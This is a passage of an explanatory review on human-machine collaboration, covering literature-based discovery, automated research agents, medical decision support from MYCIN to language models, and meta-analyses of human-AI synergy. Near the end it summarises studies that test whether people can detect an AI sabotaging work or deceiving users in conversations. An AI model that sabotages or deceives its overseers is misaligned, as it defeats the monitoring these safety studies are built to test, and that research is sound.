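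Swanson later connected magnesium with migraine and the amino acid arginine with the hormone somatomedin C, according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*. He also worked with the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser on ARROWSMITH, a program to make such searches easier.

A scientist who starts with only a disease could have as many as 10,000 pairs of term and substance to consider, if articles on the disease yielded 50 terms and each term led to 200 substances. Smalheiser and Torvik (2008) write that the project concentrated on "two-node" searches, in which the scientist supplies both ends, such as magnesium and migraine. The program lists words and phrases that occur in the titles of both sets of articles. The scientist discards useless ones, such as "patients", and can read the titles from the two fields side by side for each one that remains. The program saves the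 reading needed to find candidate linking terms, but the scientist must still judge whether a link is plausible and whether the two subjects are worth comparing.

It is hard to say how often this leads to discoveries. Developers have often tested later systems by checking whether they could rediscover Swanson's links. Success shows that a system can find a good link that is already known, but not how many of its other suggestions are worthless. Finding that out would take laboratory work or trials. *EpiphaNet*, which describes a tool for exploring such associations, notes that very few studies have observed scientists using these systems. Its developers analysed over six hours of scientists' work with the tool, but only qualitatively. Biomedical researchers were also slow to adopt Swanson's approach, according to The Scientist's *Program Uncovers Hidden Connections in the Literature*.

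### How often should a person intervene in automated research?

Language models can write hypotheses as well as find the links. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several research assistants of this kind. Google's AI co-scientist (2025) has several agents debate hypotheses but does not run experiments. Agent Laboratory (2025) lets users choose how often to give feedback, and its developers reported that human participation at each stage improved the results.

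AutoResearchClaw goes from an idea to a finished paper in 23 stages. One agent proposes bold hypotheses, another checks whether they are feasible, a third looks for weaknesses, and a fourth combines their output into two to four hypotheses that an experiment could refute. The system then writes and runs the code, repairs failed experiments or changes direction, and drafts the paper. The system also checks that every number in the results appears in the experiment's records.

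Liu and colleagues ran the system on ten machine-learning topics with seven levels of human intervention. They counted a paper as acceptable if it scored at least 5 out of 10, and they report the share of completed runs that met this standard. The last column below converts that share into a number out of all ten topics.

| Mode | Stages with human input | Papers completed | Average score | Acceptable papers, out of ten topics |
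|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Before the experiment only | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| After the experiment only | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Six chosen decisions ("CoPilot") | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Every phase boundary | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Input at six chosen points, including the hypothesis, the experiment's design and the analysis, gave the best results. For example, on a topic about cross-validation, a way of estimating how well a model will perform on new data, the automatic run compared eight versions of the method and reported exactly zero error in the estimates from all eight. These numbers were real outputs of the experiment, so they passed the system's check, but they could not show which version was best. In the CoPilot run, the advice was to make sure that the versions gave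 different results, and the resulting paper could compare them.

Advice given only after the experiment could not make up for a run that had produced no usable data. When advice came only beforehand, it led to feasible experiments, but the papers still contained claims that the results did not support.

The poor result for approving every stage is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues write that each mode received the same input at the stages it covered. If so, the person who approved all 23 stages gave the same advice as in CoPilot mode plus some harmless approvals, and it is unclear why the average score fell by two points. They attribute the drop to noise from the approvals. But they also describe the input in that mode as mostly approvals, so it may have contained less advice. Their counts of interventions also conflict, with 19 for CoPilot and 29 for step-by-step approval in the text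 but 6 and 23 in the table.

The researchers scripted the interventions in advance and no live person took part, so the experiment could not measure tiredness, carelessness or the time that people would need. It tested how much good advice helps at different stages, assuming an expert would give it. In the cross-validation example, the scores came from the system's own quality check, one of the stages where the scripted expert intervened in CoPilot mode.

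Human advice mattered much less in a separate test on 25 topics, where only the experiments were scored, on a scale from 0 to 1. CoPilot scored 0.648, the automatic version 0.596, and an older automatic system, AI Scientist v2, 0.419. When Liu and colleagues ran the automatic version three times on each of the ten topics and kept the best paper, the average score rose to 5.62, higher than with approval at every stage. But only three of the ten papers were acceptable, compared with five from a single run with advice at three fixed checkpoints. Three runs cost about $9 to $45.

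## How has amplification fared in medical and other decision support?

Decision support is software that helps people decide what to do once they have found the relevant information and worked out what it means. Gorry and Morton (1971) wrote in *A Framework for Management Information Systems* that computers spread quickly through companies between 1955 and 1970, but that very few of the resulting systems changed how managers made decisions. They blamed developers for building every system as if all decisions were alike.

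They took from the economist Herbert Simon the idea that a decision has three phases: noticing a problem, working out possible responses and choosing one. A decision is structured if someone can write rules for all three. For example, when stock of a standard part falls below a set level, a formula gives the quantity to order, √(2DS/H), where D is yearly demand, S the cost of placing an order and H the cost of storing one part for a year. A factory that uses 10,000 parts a year, and pays $50 per order and $4 a year to store each part, should order 500 at a time. Buying another company is unstructured, so a computer can only supply data and display it usefully. For decisions in between, the computer can handle the phases that have rules and leave the others to the manager.

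In this scheme managers keep the decisions nobody can yet write rules for, so the boundary between their work and the computer's moves as rules are found. Reordering stock had recently been skilled work for well-paid middle managers, but by 1971 a formula did better than most of them on standard items. Gorry and Morton noticed that supporting an unstructured decision speeds up this shift, because the designers have to study how the manager decides and may discover rules. They were not worried about managers running out of work, since they expected ten more problems for every one solved.

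They also thought that most managers had enough information but lacked good methods for understanding it. They concluded that a system should teach its user something about the business, which is close to what Engelbart wanted. They argued from examples and did not measure whether any manager made better decisions.

### MYCIN's good advice

Medicine has produced many more measurements. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, recommended antibiotics using rules that came largely from specialists. Its developers tested it on meningitis, an infection that doctors often have to treat before the laboratory has identified the cause (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*).

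A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patients had actually received counted as a tenth set. Eight outside specialists then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

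| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (average 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| The patients' own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
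| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and the judges often disagreed with one another, which suggests that it did about as well as the specialists. In all three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone and at least half the judges preferred two drugs. The patients' own doctors also never missed a treatable cause, but they tended to do this by prescribing several drugs at once.

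The test showed that MYCIN could give good advice, but not whether doctors would prescribe better with it, because none of the doctors in the test used it. MYCIN never entered routine use, so nobody found out whether it would improve their prescribing.

MYCIN's developers explained in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* why it was not adopted in practice. Most physicians were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics and felt no need for help. A doctor who wanted advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results already on other Stanford computers. A consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Because MYCIN controlled the conversation, a doctor who knew the crucial fact had to wait until the program asked for it. Two of the medical experts were also leaving, funding was hard to find, and the researchers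 had become more interested in building something new. Work on MYCIN stopped in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its knowledge badly out of date.

The group's next program, ONCOCIN, helped doctors follow experimental chemotherapy plans. It replaced a paper form they already had to fill in. They could enter data in any order, and by the time they finished, the program had usually worked out a treatment, which they could accept or change. Many of their changes had nothing to do with the quality of the advice. The process took five to seven minutes. The Stanford cancer clinic began using ONCOCIN on a limited scale in May 1981.

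### The "Greek Oracle"

INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, was built to diagnose diseases across the whole of internal medicine, a much broader task than MYCIN's. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) describes how volunteers spent two to four weeks reading the literature on each disease. They gave every symptom or test result one number for how strongly it suggests the disease and another for how often patients with the disease have it. For alcoholic hepatitis, fever scores 0 out of 5 on the first and 4 out of 5 on the second, because most patients with the disease have a fever, but so do people with many other illnesses.

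Miller reprints a consultation about a woman over 55 with jaundice, a swollen abdomen and an enlarged liver. The user entered 50 findings that were present and 15 that were absent, choosing each from a fixed vocabulary of about 3,550 phrases. The program narrowed the possibilities to two liver diseases, chronic active hepatitis and primary biliary cirrhosis. It prompted the user for her cholesterol, which nobody had recorded, and for fatty deposits in her skin and an abnormal kind of red blood cell, both of which were absent. After a few more questions it diagnosed chronic active hepatitis. It then returned to the findings that this did not explain and added two complications of liver disease.

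The diagnoses were sound, but the doctor had contributed only data, and such a consultation typically took 60 to 90 minutes. Miller came to think that this was the wrong kind of help, because few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that doctors were reluctant to accept such programs partly because early developers had adopted the ambitious oracle model, in which the doctor hands over the facts and waits for the answer.

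Miller and his colleagues rebuilt INTERNIST-1 as Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a set of personal-computer tools that used the same medical knowledge. A doctor could look up diseases that resemble gout, or enter a few puzzling findings and see what might explain them together. Given fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell measurement, QMR quickly listed 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top, and the doctor decided which to pursue.

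QMR could also criticise a diagnosis that the doctor proposed. Suppose that the doctor of the woman with jaundice already suspects primary biliary cirrhosis. QMR's method is to produce three lists, which for her might include:

- findings that the diagnosis explains, such as her jaundice
- findings that the doctor would expect but that are absent, such as the fatty deposits in her skin
- findings that nobody has recorded and that would be worth checking, such as her cholesterol, since a high level would favour the doctor's suspicion.

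The oracle and the critic draw on the same knowledge here. The critic's output is easier to use because it shows the doctor what counts against a particular diagnosis and which test might confirm it or rule it out. But it depends on the doctor starting with a good idea. None of the three lists includes chronic active hepatitis, so the doctor would have to ask QMR separately for other explanations.

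In 1999 Charles Friedman and colleagues measured how much such programs improved diagnosis. They gave 216 faculty physicians, residents and medical students difficult cases and let them consult either QMR or a similar program, Iliad. The correct diagnosis appeared on their lists of possible diagnoses in 39.5% of cases before the consultation and 45.4% afterwards, and students gained the most. The improvement was modest, and the participants worked from written summaries rather than seeing patients.

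QMR went on sale in the 1990s but is no longer sold. Miller suspects that sales faltered because buyers had too little training. At medical meetings, his team had found that even very capable doctors needed more than a one-hour lecture. They had to work on their own problems with an experienced user. Engelbart had insisted on training for the same reason, and the requirement put off many of his potential users.

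### Programs that criticise the doctor's plan

Other researchers built programs mainly to critique their users' plans. ATTENDING, which Perry Miller (1983) described in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, reviewed an anaesthetist's plan for a patient and discussed its risks and the trade-offs between them. Miller thought this approach would have social and legal advantages over programs that in effect tell physicians how to practise. ATTENDING was first used experimentally, to teach anaesthesia residents.

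Gertner's *Critiquing* (1994) applied the idea to emergencies. In her example, an inexperienced surgeon is treating a patient with a gunshot wound in the abdomen who is losing blood rapidly. The surgeon plans to order a CT scan and then operate. A senior colleague points out that an ordinary X-ray would give the same information faster, and that a chest X-ray would show whether the bullet had travelled upwards.

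An earlier program, TraumAID, produced its own plan for such patients, which the surgeon had to compare with his own. Gertner's addition, TraumaTIQ, was meant to behave like the senior colleague. It would use the order for a CT scan to infer what the surgeon was trying to find out, compare that with TraumAID's plan, and comment before anyone carried out the order. If the differences were trivial, it would display nothing, which matters as much as the comments because a surgeon in an emergency has no attention to spare.

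Gertner argued that physicians were more likely to accept a critic than a program that pre-empted their decisions, and that a critic could allow for several acceptable ways to treat the same patient. But in her evidence, expert judges found the care patients actually received unacceptable in 14 of 97 cases, and TraumAID's plans unacceptable in 4. If those figures hold up in practice, a surgeon who ignores the critic will often be wrong to do so, and the case for letting the surgeon lead rests on physicians' greater willingness to accept a critic and on whatever the surgeon can see that the program can't.

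A critiquing program also has to know what the doctor intends. HyperCritic, described in van der Lei's *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records* (1991), avoided asking by reading general practitioners' records, and commented on how they treated high blood pressure. This saves the doctor typing, but doctors don't write records for that purpose, so the program may have to guess why they chose a drug. A more recent program, DiscovErr, checks diabetes care against guidelines. *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* reports that two diabetes experts reviewed 172 of its comments and both judged 89% of them important. The experts did not test whether the comments improved anyone's treatment.

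Doctors may want decision support that is more like a conversation. In *An exploration of expectations and perceptions of practicing physicians*, several complained that they could not argue with a system as they would with a colleague. One said that the exchange "ends with a suggestion".

### What happened to practice and to patients

By the 1990s, writers commonly claimed that no diagnostic system was in widespread use. *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Miller, 1994) called this misleading because, although no single program dominated, many programs, most of them simple, were already widely used. Much of today's decision support is similarly simple, such as reminders that a patient is due for a vaccination or warnings that two drugs interact.

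Decision support can greatly improve scores on set tasks. *Outcomes of clinical decision support systems in real-world perioperative care*, a review of support for anaesthetists, includes a study in which 259 trainees and faculty answered 20 questions about patients on blood-thinning drugs. Those with decision support scored 92.4% on average, and those without it scored 68.0%. The large gain is unsurprising, because the tool in effect gave its users the guidance that the questions tested.

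The effects in ordinary care are much smaller. A 2020 meta-analysis in the *BMJ* by Janice Kwan and colleagues pooled 122 controlled trials covering about 1.2 million patients. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6), or about one extra patient in 17. The results varied widely, and the most successful quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 points or more.

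Thirty of the trials also reported whether patients reached a clinical target, such as controlled blood pressure. The median improvement on this measure was 0.3 percentage points, or about one patient in 330. A reminder can get a doctor to write a prescription, but the patient still has to take the drug and respond to it, and many trials were too short or too small to detect much benefit. A reminder also does little for the doctor's understanding, because it mostly prompts an action that somebody else has already decided is right. These trials are therefore better evidence about adherence to guidelines than about amplified judgement.

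### Doctors with language models

Language models removed several of MYCIN's practical problems. A doctor can describe a case in ordinary words, volunteer facts in any order and argue with the answer. In a trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, and both groups could use their usual reference sources. Graders scored the physicians' diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against them, and their proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

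The model diagnosed better than the physicians on this test, yet having access to it barely helped them. This may be partly because the researchers wrote the prompt for the model when it worked alone, while the physicians had no training in how to prompt it. But the result also contradicts Brooks's assumption that a person with a machine need never do worse than the machine alone. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial is best read as an early result about how people used such models.

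Later trials found larger gains. In 2025 Goh's group tested 92 physicians on treatment decisions, which often have no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without and took about two minutes longer per case. This time the model alone did no better than the physicians who used it.

Another 2025 trial, by Selin Everett and colleagues, came close to comparing the oracle with the critic. Seventy clinicians used a version of GPT that gave its own assessment and then set out where it agreed and disagreed with theirs. Some saw the model's assessment before giving their own, and others gave theirs first. They scored 85% and 82% respectively, both above the 75% scored with conventional resources, and the difference between the two groups was small enough to be chance. The trial therefore gives little support to the idea that a program is useful only if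 it waits for the doctor's plan. Both groups received an explicit comparison of the two opinions, which may have mattered more than the order.

The most informative study, by Robert Korom and colleagues (2025), followed 39,849 visits to 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health, which carried out the study with OpenAI. Some clinicians had a tool called AI Consult, which checked their notes and decisions in the background. It showed a green light if it found no problem, a yellow light for something worth checking, and a red light for a possible danger that the clinician had to read about before going on. The design is similar to Gertner's in that the clinician leads and the program interrupts only when something seems wrong.

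Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reviewers worked from written records, so some of the gain may reflect better notes. Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Later, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could be chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a study would need to be very large to show an effect on health.

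People without medical training have gained less. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. The people using the models often left out information the model needed or failed to pick the right suggestion from its reply, whereas a doctor has some idea of which details matter.

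Meanwhile, the machines' lead on difficult written cases has grown. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. Journals choose such cases because they are unusual, and the physicians were generalists who could not use search engines or consult colleagues. The gap is wide enough that the comparison is still meaningful despite those handicaps, but it is little evidence of how the same physicians would do using the system.

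### Why good predictions did not help radiologists

An experiment by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that professional radiologists judged chest X-rays about as well on average with an AI's predictions as without them, even though the AI alone was more accurate than roughly three-quarters of the radiologists. The researchers also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. Moehring explained the results in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*.

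The radiologists took the AI's predictions into account but made two mistakes in combining them with their own judgement. One was underweighting the AI, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a patient starts with a 50% chance of pneumonia. The radiologist's reading of the X-ray favours pneumonia by 3 to 1, and the AI's prediction is against it by 9 to 1. If the two are independent, the combined odds are 3 to 9, a 25% chance of pneumonia. A radiologist who gives the AI only half its proper weight treats its 9 to 1 as 3 to 1 (the square root, because odds multiply). The two then cancel out, and the estimate stays at 50%.

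The other mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction each favour pneumonia by 3 to 1. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 9 to 1, a 90% chance of pneumonia. But if both are based on the same shadow, the AI's prediction adds nothing and the chance is still 75%. The radiologists tended to treat the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading. According to Moehring, this made their diagnoses worse in cases where the AI's prediction was uncertain.

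The clinical history did improve the radiologists' accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's opinion with their own properly, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to a radiologist with the AI's help. Moehring has suggested changing the AI as well, because a slightly less accurate program trained on information the radiologist doesn't already have could make the pair more accurate than a better program that repeats what the radiologist has seen. A hospital that buys the program with the highest test score might then choose the wrong one.

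## Do people and machines together do better than either alone?

A person working with a machine can do better in two senses. If the pair beats what the person would have done alone, there is a gain over the unaided person. If it also beats what the machine would have done alone, there is synergy. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, write the difference as two formulas, where P is the score on some task, H the human and A the machine:

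gain = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Suppose an investigator finds 60 payments by hand and 75 with the help of a program that would have found 80 by itself. The gain over the investigator alone is 15, and the synergy, measured against the program alone, is −5. Engelbart was concerned only with the gain, which is the right measure if law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A company deciding whether to pay for the investigator's time would also want to know the synergy.

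### How much room is there for synergy?

Suppose a person and a machine judge the same 100 cases. The person is right on 70, the machine is right on 80, and both are wrong on 8.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Person wrong | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The person, the machine or both are right on 92 cases, so someone who always knew which answer to pick would score 92. The choice matters only in the 34 cases where one is right and the other wrong. Tossing a coin would get 17 of those right on average. Adding the 58 cases where both are right gives 75, which is fewer than the machine gets alone. To beat the machine, the chooser has to be right in at least 23 of the 34, or about two-thirds.

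No method that picks one of the two answers can do better than 92. A person and a machine that discuss a case might do better by reaching an answer that neither had at first.

The ceiling depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If the person was also wrong on all 20 cases the machine got wrong, the ceiling would be 80, leaving no room for synergy. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 6 cases (30% of the machine's 20 errors), and the ceiling would be 94.

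*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared predictions by people and language models on forecasting and social science benchmarks and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

Byun and Wilder also worked out what this means for a forecaster who doesn't know how good the machine is. In their simplest model, the forecaster can be sure of gaining from the machine's prediction only if

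γ < δ × s

where γ is the most that the two sets of errors might vary together, δ is the least that the machine's predictions might vary with the truth, and s is the share of the variation in the forecaster's own predictions that is error. If δ is 0.5 and s is 0.4, γ can be anything below 0.2. For an expert whose s is only 0.1, it must be below 0.05. The better the forecaster, the more the machine's errors have to differ from theirs before relying on it is safe. This concerns only the gain over the unaided person, so synergy would be harder still.

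### What the experiments add up to

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, machines alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points.

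The combinations beat people alone by an average of 0.64, but fell short of the better party alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The second figure varied with the task and with who was stronger:

| Experiments | Average g against the better party alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| Person better than machine | +0.46 |
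| Machine better than person | −0.54 |

The result for creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between it and the result for decision tasks is probably real.

One study in the collection used the same design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. At identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this directly, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision, so a person who could not tell a good suggestion from a bad one would make the combined result worse.

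Their analysis includes only tasks that a person and a machine could each do alone. It therefore leaves out some of what Licklider hoped for, such as help in working out what the problem is. For example, if an investigator thought of a useful new column halfway through, an experiment that scored only the original table would not count that contribution.

The experiments also ended in June 2023, before most research on language models. In October 2026 the same team published a successor restricted to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes also had a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall was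 0.20. The confidence interval overlaps the earlier one, so we can't conclude that combinations have got worse, but they have not clearly improved either.

People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of the job. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that divided the work in advance, and their positive average result could have been due to chance. The association is clearer in the newer analysis, but the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

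AI agents did nearly all the work for the 2026 analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers, which makes it close to full automation by the definitions used here. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers describe their own checks as only a sanity check and want larger independent audits.

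### Did people have a chance to learn?

People can learn when to trust a machine only by finding out when it was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants were told which answers were correct. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no such feedback.

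Synergy averaged +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The estimated difference was 0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.69. The difference was larger in experiments where the AI also explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. An explanation might help people recognise a reliable answer if they can check it against the outcome, but only make the answer more persuasive if they can't.

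These results are correlational because none of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Berger and colleagues instead compared studies that differed in their tasks, machines and participants. Researchers who could reveal the correct answer after every case may have chosen clearer tasks, on which people would have been better at judging the machine even without feedback. The direction of the effect held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each factor in the original analysis, but this cannot rule out differences that nobody recorded.

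Case-by-case data from three studies showed that, where the signals were informative, participants learned over time to agree more with an AI that was better than they were. That is useful, but agreeing with a better machine can only bring people up to its level. Feedback is also often scarce outside the laboratory.

### Letting a program choose

A designer can collect answers from both the person and the machine and let a program pick one, usually by comparing their confidence, rather than rely on the person to decide when to trust the machine. Two 2026 studies with several researchers in common tested this on difficult questions, some about detecting deception.

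Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, put 1,886 questions to GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online, on subjects from science to spotting sabotage by an AI. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Their main comparison was with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Both teams combined several people's answers to each question by vote.

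| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI alone | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People right and AI wrong | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Perfect choice between the two | about 78% | 78.0% |
| Choice by the tested programs | 69.3% at best | 0.3 points below the better party, on average |

An improvement of about ten points was possible in both studies, but the programs achieved almost none of it. Shi and colleagues' average covers 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human help. It is generous, because for each combination they counted whichever rule for choosing had done best on the test questions. Xu and colleagues' gain of 0.4 points over the AI could easily be due to chance.

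The programs failed because confidence was a poor guide to who was right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. On Xu and colleagues' deception questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence did no better than chance. Their programs used the AI's answer for at least 93% of questions.

Both studies may overstate or understate the room for synergy in real work. Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which the AI was right less than 70% of the time in screening, because a nearly perfect AI would leave people nothing to add. But the participants were paid non-experts, and specialists might have corrected more errors. Shi and colleagues also found that people shared fewer mistakes with an AI than two AIs shared with each other. Choosing the correct answer whenever either Sonnet or Google's Gemini gave it would have scored 74.9%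 on the test questions, while doing the same with a person and either model would have scored at least 78.1%.

The teams then tried to help people before collecting their answers. Xu and colleagues showed participants the two answers the AI rated most likely on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. But nearly all the improvement came on questions the AI had got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On the questions it had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

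Shi and colleagues tested a method that split each question into smaller ones, filled in the answers Gemini gave with high confidence, and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy was 64.5% for people with this help and 62.5% for people without it, but on questions Gemini got wrong, accuracy was 21.8% with help and 36.2% without. Gemini was wrong on about 37% of the questions, so the share on which a person could correct it fell from about 13% to 8%, and the highest accuracy the pair could reach fell from about 77% to 71%. The comparison between the two groups was not randomised, so some of the difference may have other causes.

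Splitting a question into smaller ones can also leave out the thing people need to judge. Xu and colleagues asked participants to judge whether an AI in a conversation was being deceptive. GPT-5-mini sometimes broke the conversation into questions about its subject, such as the gardening advice, and included none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. This kind of help did not improve accuracy on any of the three deception datasets.

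### When does overruling the machine help?

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved exactly when a person and a machine together do better than either alone, assuming that the final decision always keeps an answer on which both agree. In cases where they disagree and the decision follows the person, the person must be right more often than not, and the same must hold for the machine in cases where the decision follows the machine.

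Suppose that in the 100 cases the person overrules the machine in 14 of the 34 disagreements and is right in nine. Each correct overruling adds one to the machine's 80 and each mistaken one takes one away, so the pair scores 80 + 9 − 5 = 84. In the other 20 the person gives way, and the machine is right in 17, so counting from the person's 70 gives the same total, 70 + 17 − 3 = 84. If the person had been right in only five of the 14, the pair would have scored 76, better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone.

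Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column below counts the cases where the clinicians kept their own answer when the AI disagreed.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Own answer kept: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 |
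| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 |
| Risk of gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 |
| Lesions in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 |
| Lesions in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 |

The first four show a gain over the unaided clinicians but no synergy. In all four, the AI was better than the clinicians, and when the clinicians overruled it, they were wrong more often than right. In the last three, the clinicians alone were at least as good as the AI, which matches the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis.

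In the four studies without synergy, clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of their disagreements with the AI. This suggests that the AI did little to discourage them from correcting it, although Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI has that effect. The clinicians would have scored higher by always accepting the AI's answer. Like the radiologists who gave an AI's predictions too little weight, they corrected it often but not well. In five of the seven studies, researchers simulated the AI, so clinicians may respond differently to a system they know from daily work.

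### Talking a problem through

In most of these experiments the machine gives one answer and the person accepts or rejects it. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, studied people who could hold a conversation with it. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a language model. People alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o alone 71%, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B alone 39%.

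Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by 16. They call these gains synergy, but measure them against people working alone, whose accuracy was 55.5%. The gains bring accuracy to roughly 80% with GPT-4o and 72% with Llama. Both totals are higher than either the person or the model achieved alone, so the pairs seem to have passed this stricter test too. People also improved on questions that the model could not answer by itself, so they were not just copying its answers.

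They ran the same analysis on an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice and an explanation but could not reply. People with the AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong, and captured only 21% to 38% of the gain that perfect choices would have given. The two experiments used different tasks and participants, so the comparison does not prove that conversation caused the difference in results. People who can ask again also get a second attempt from the model, which could explain some of the improvement.

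Skill at working with the AI was partly separate from skill at answering the questions alone. The correlation between the two was at most about 0.64, so the people who did best alone were likely, but not certain, to do best with AI. People whose messages showed more awareness of what the model knew did better with it, but no better when working alone. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably answer many more of these questions by itself, leaving less for the person to add.

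### What happened in chess

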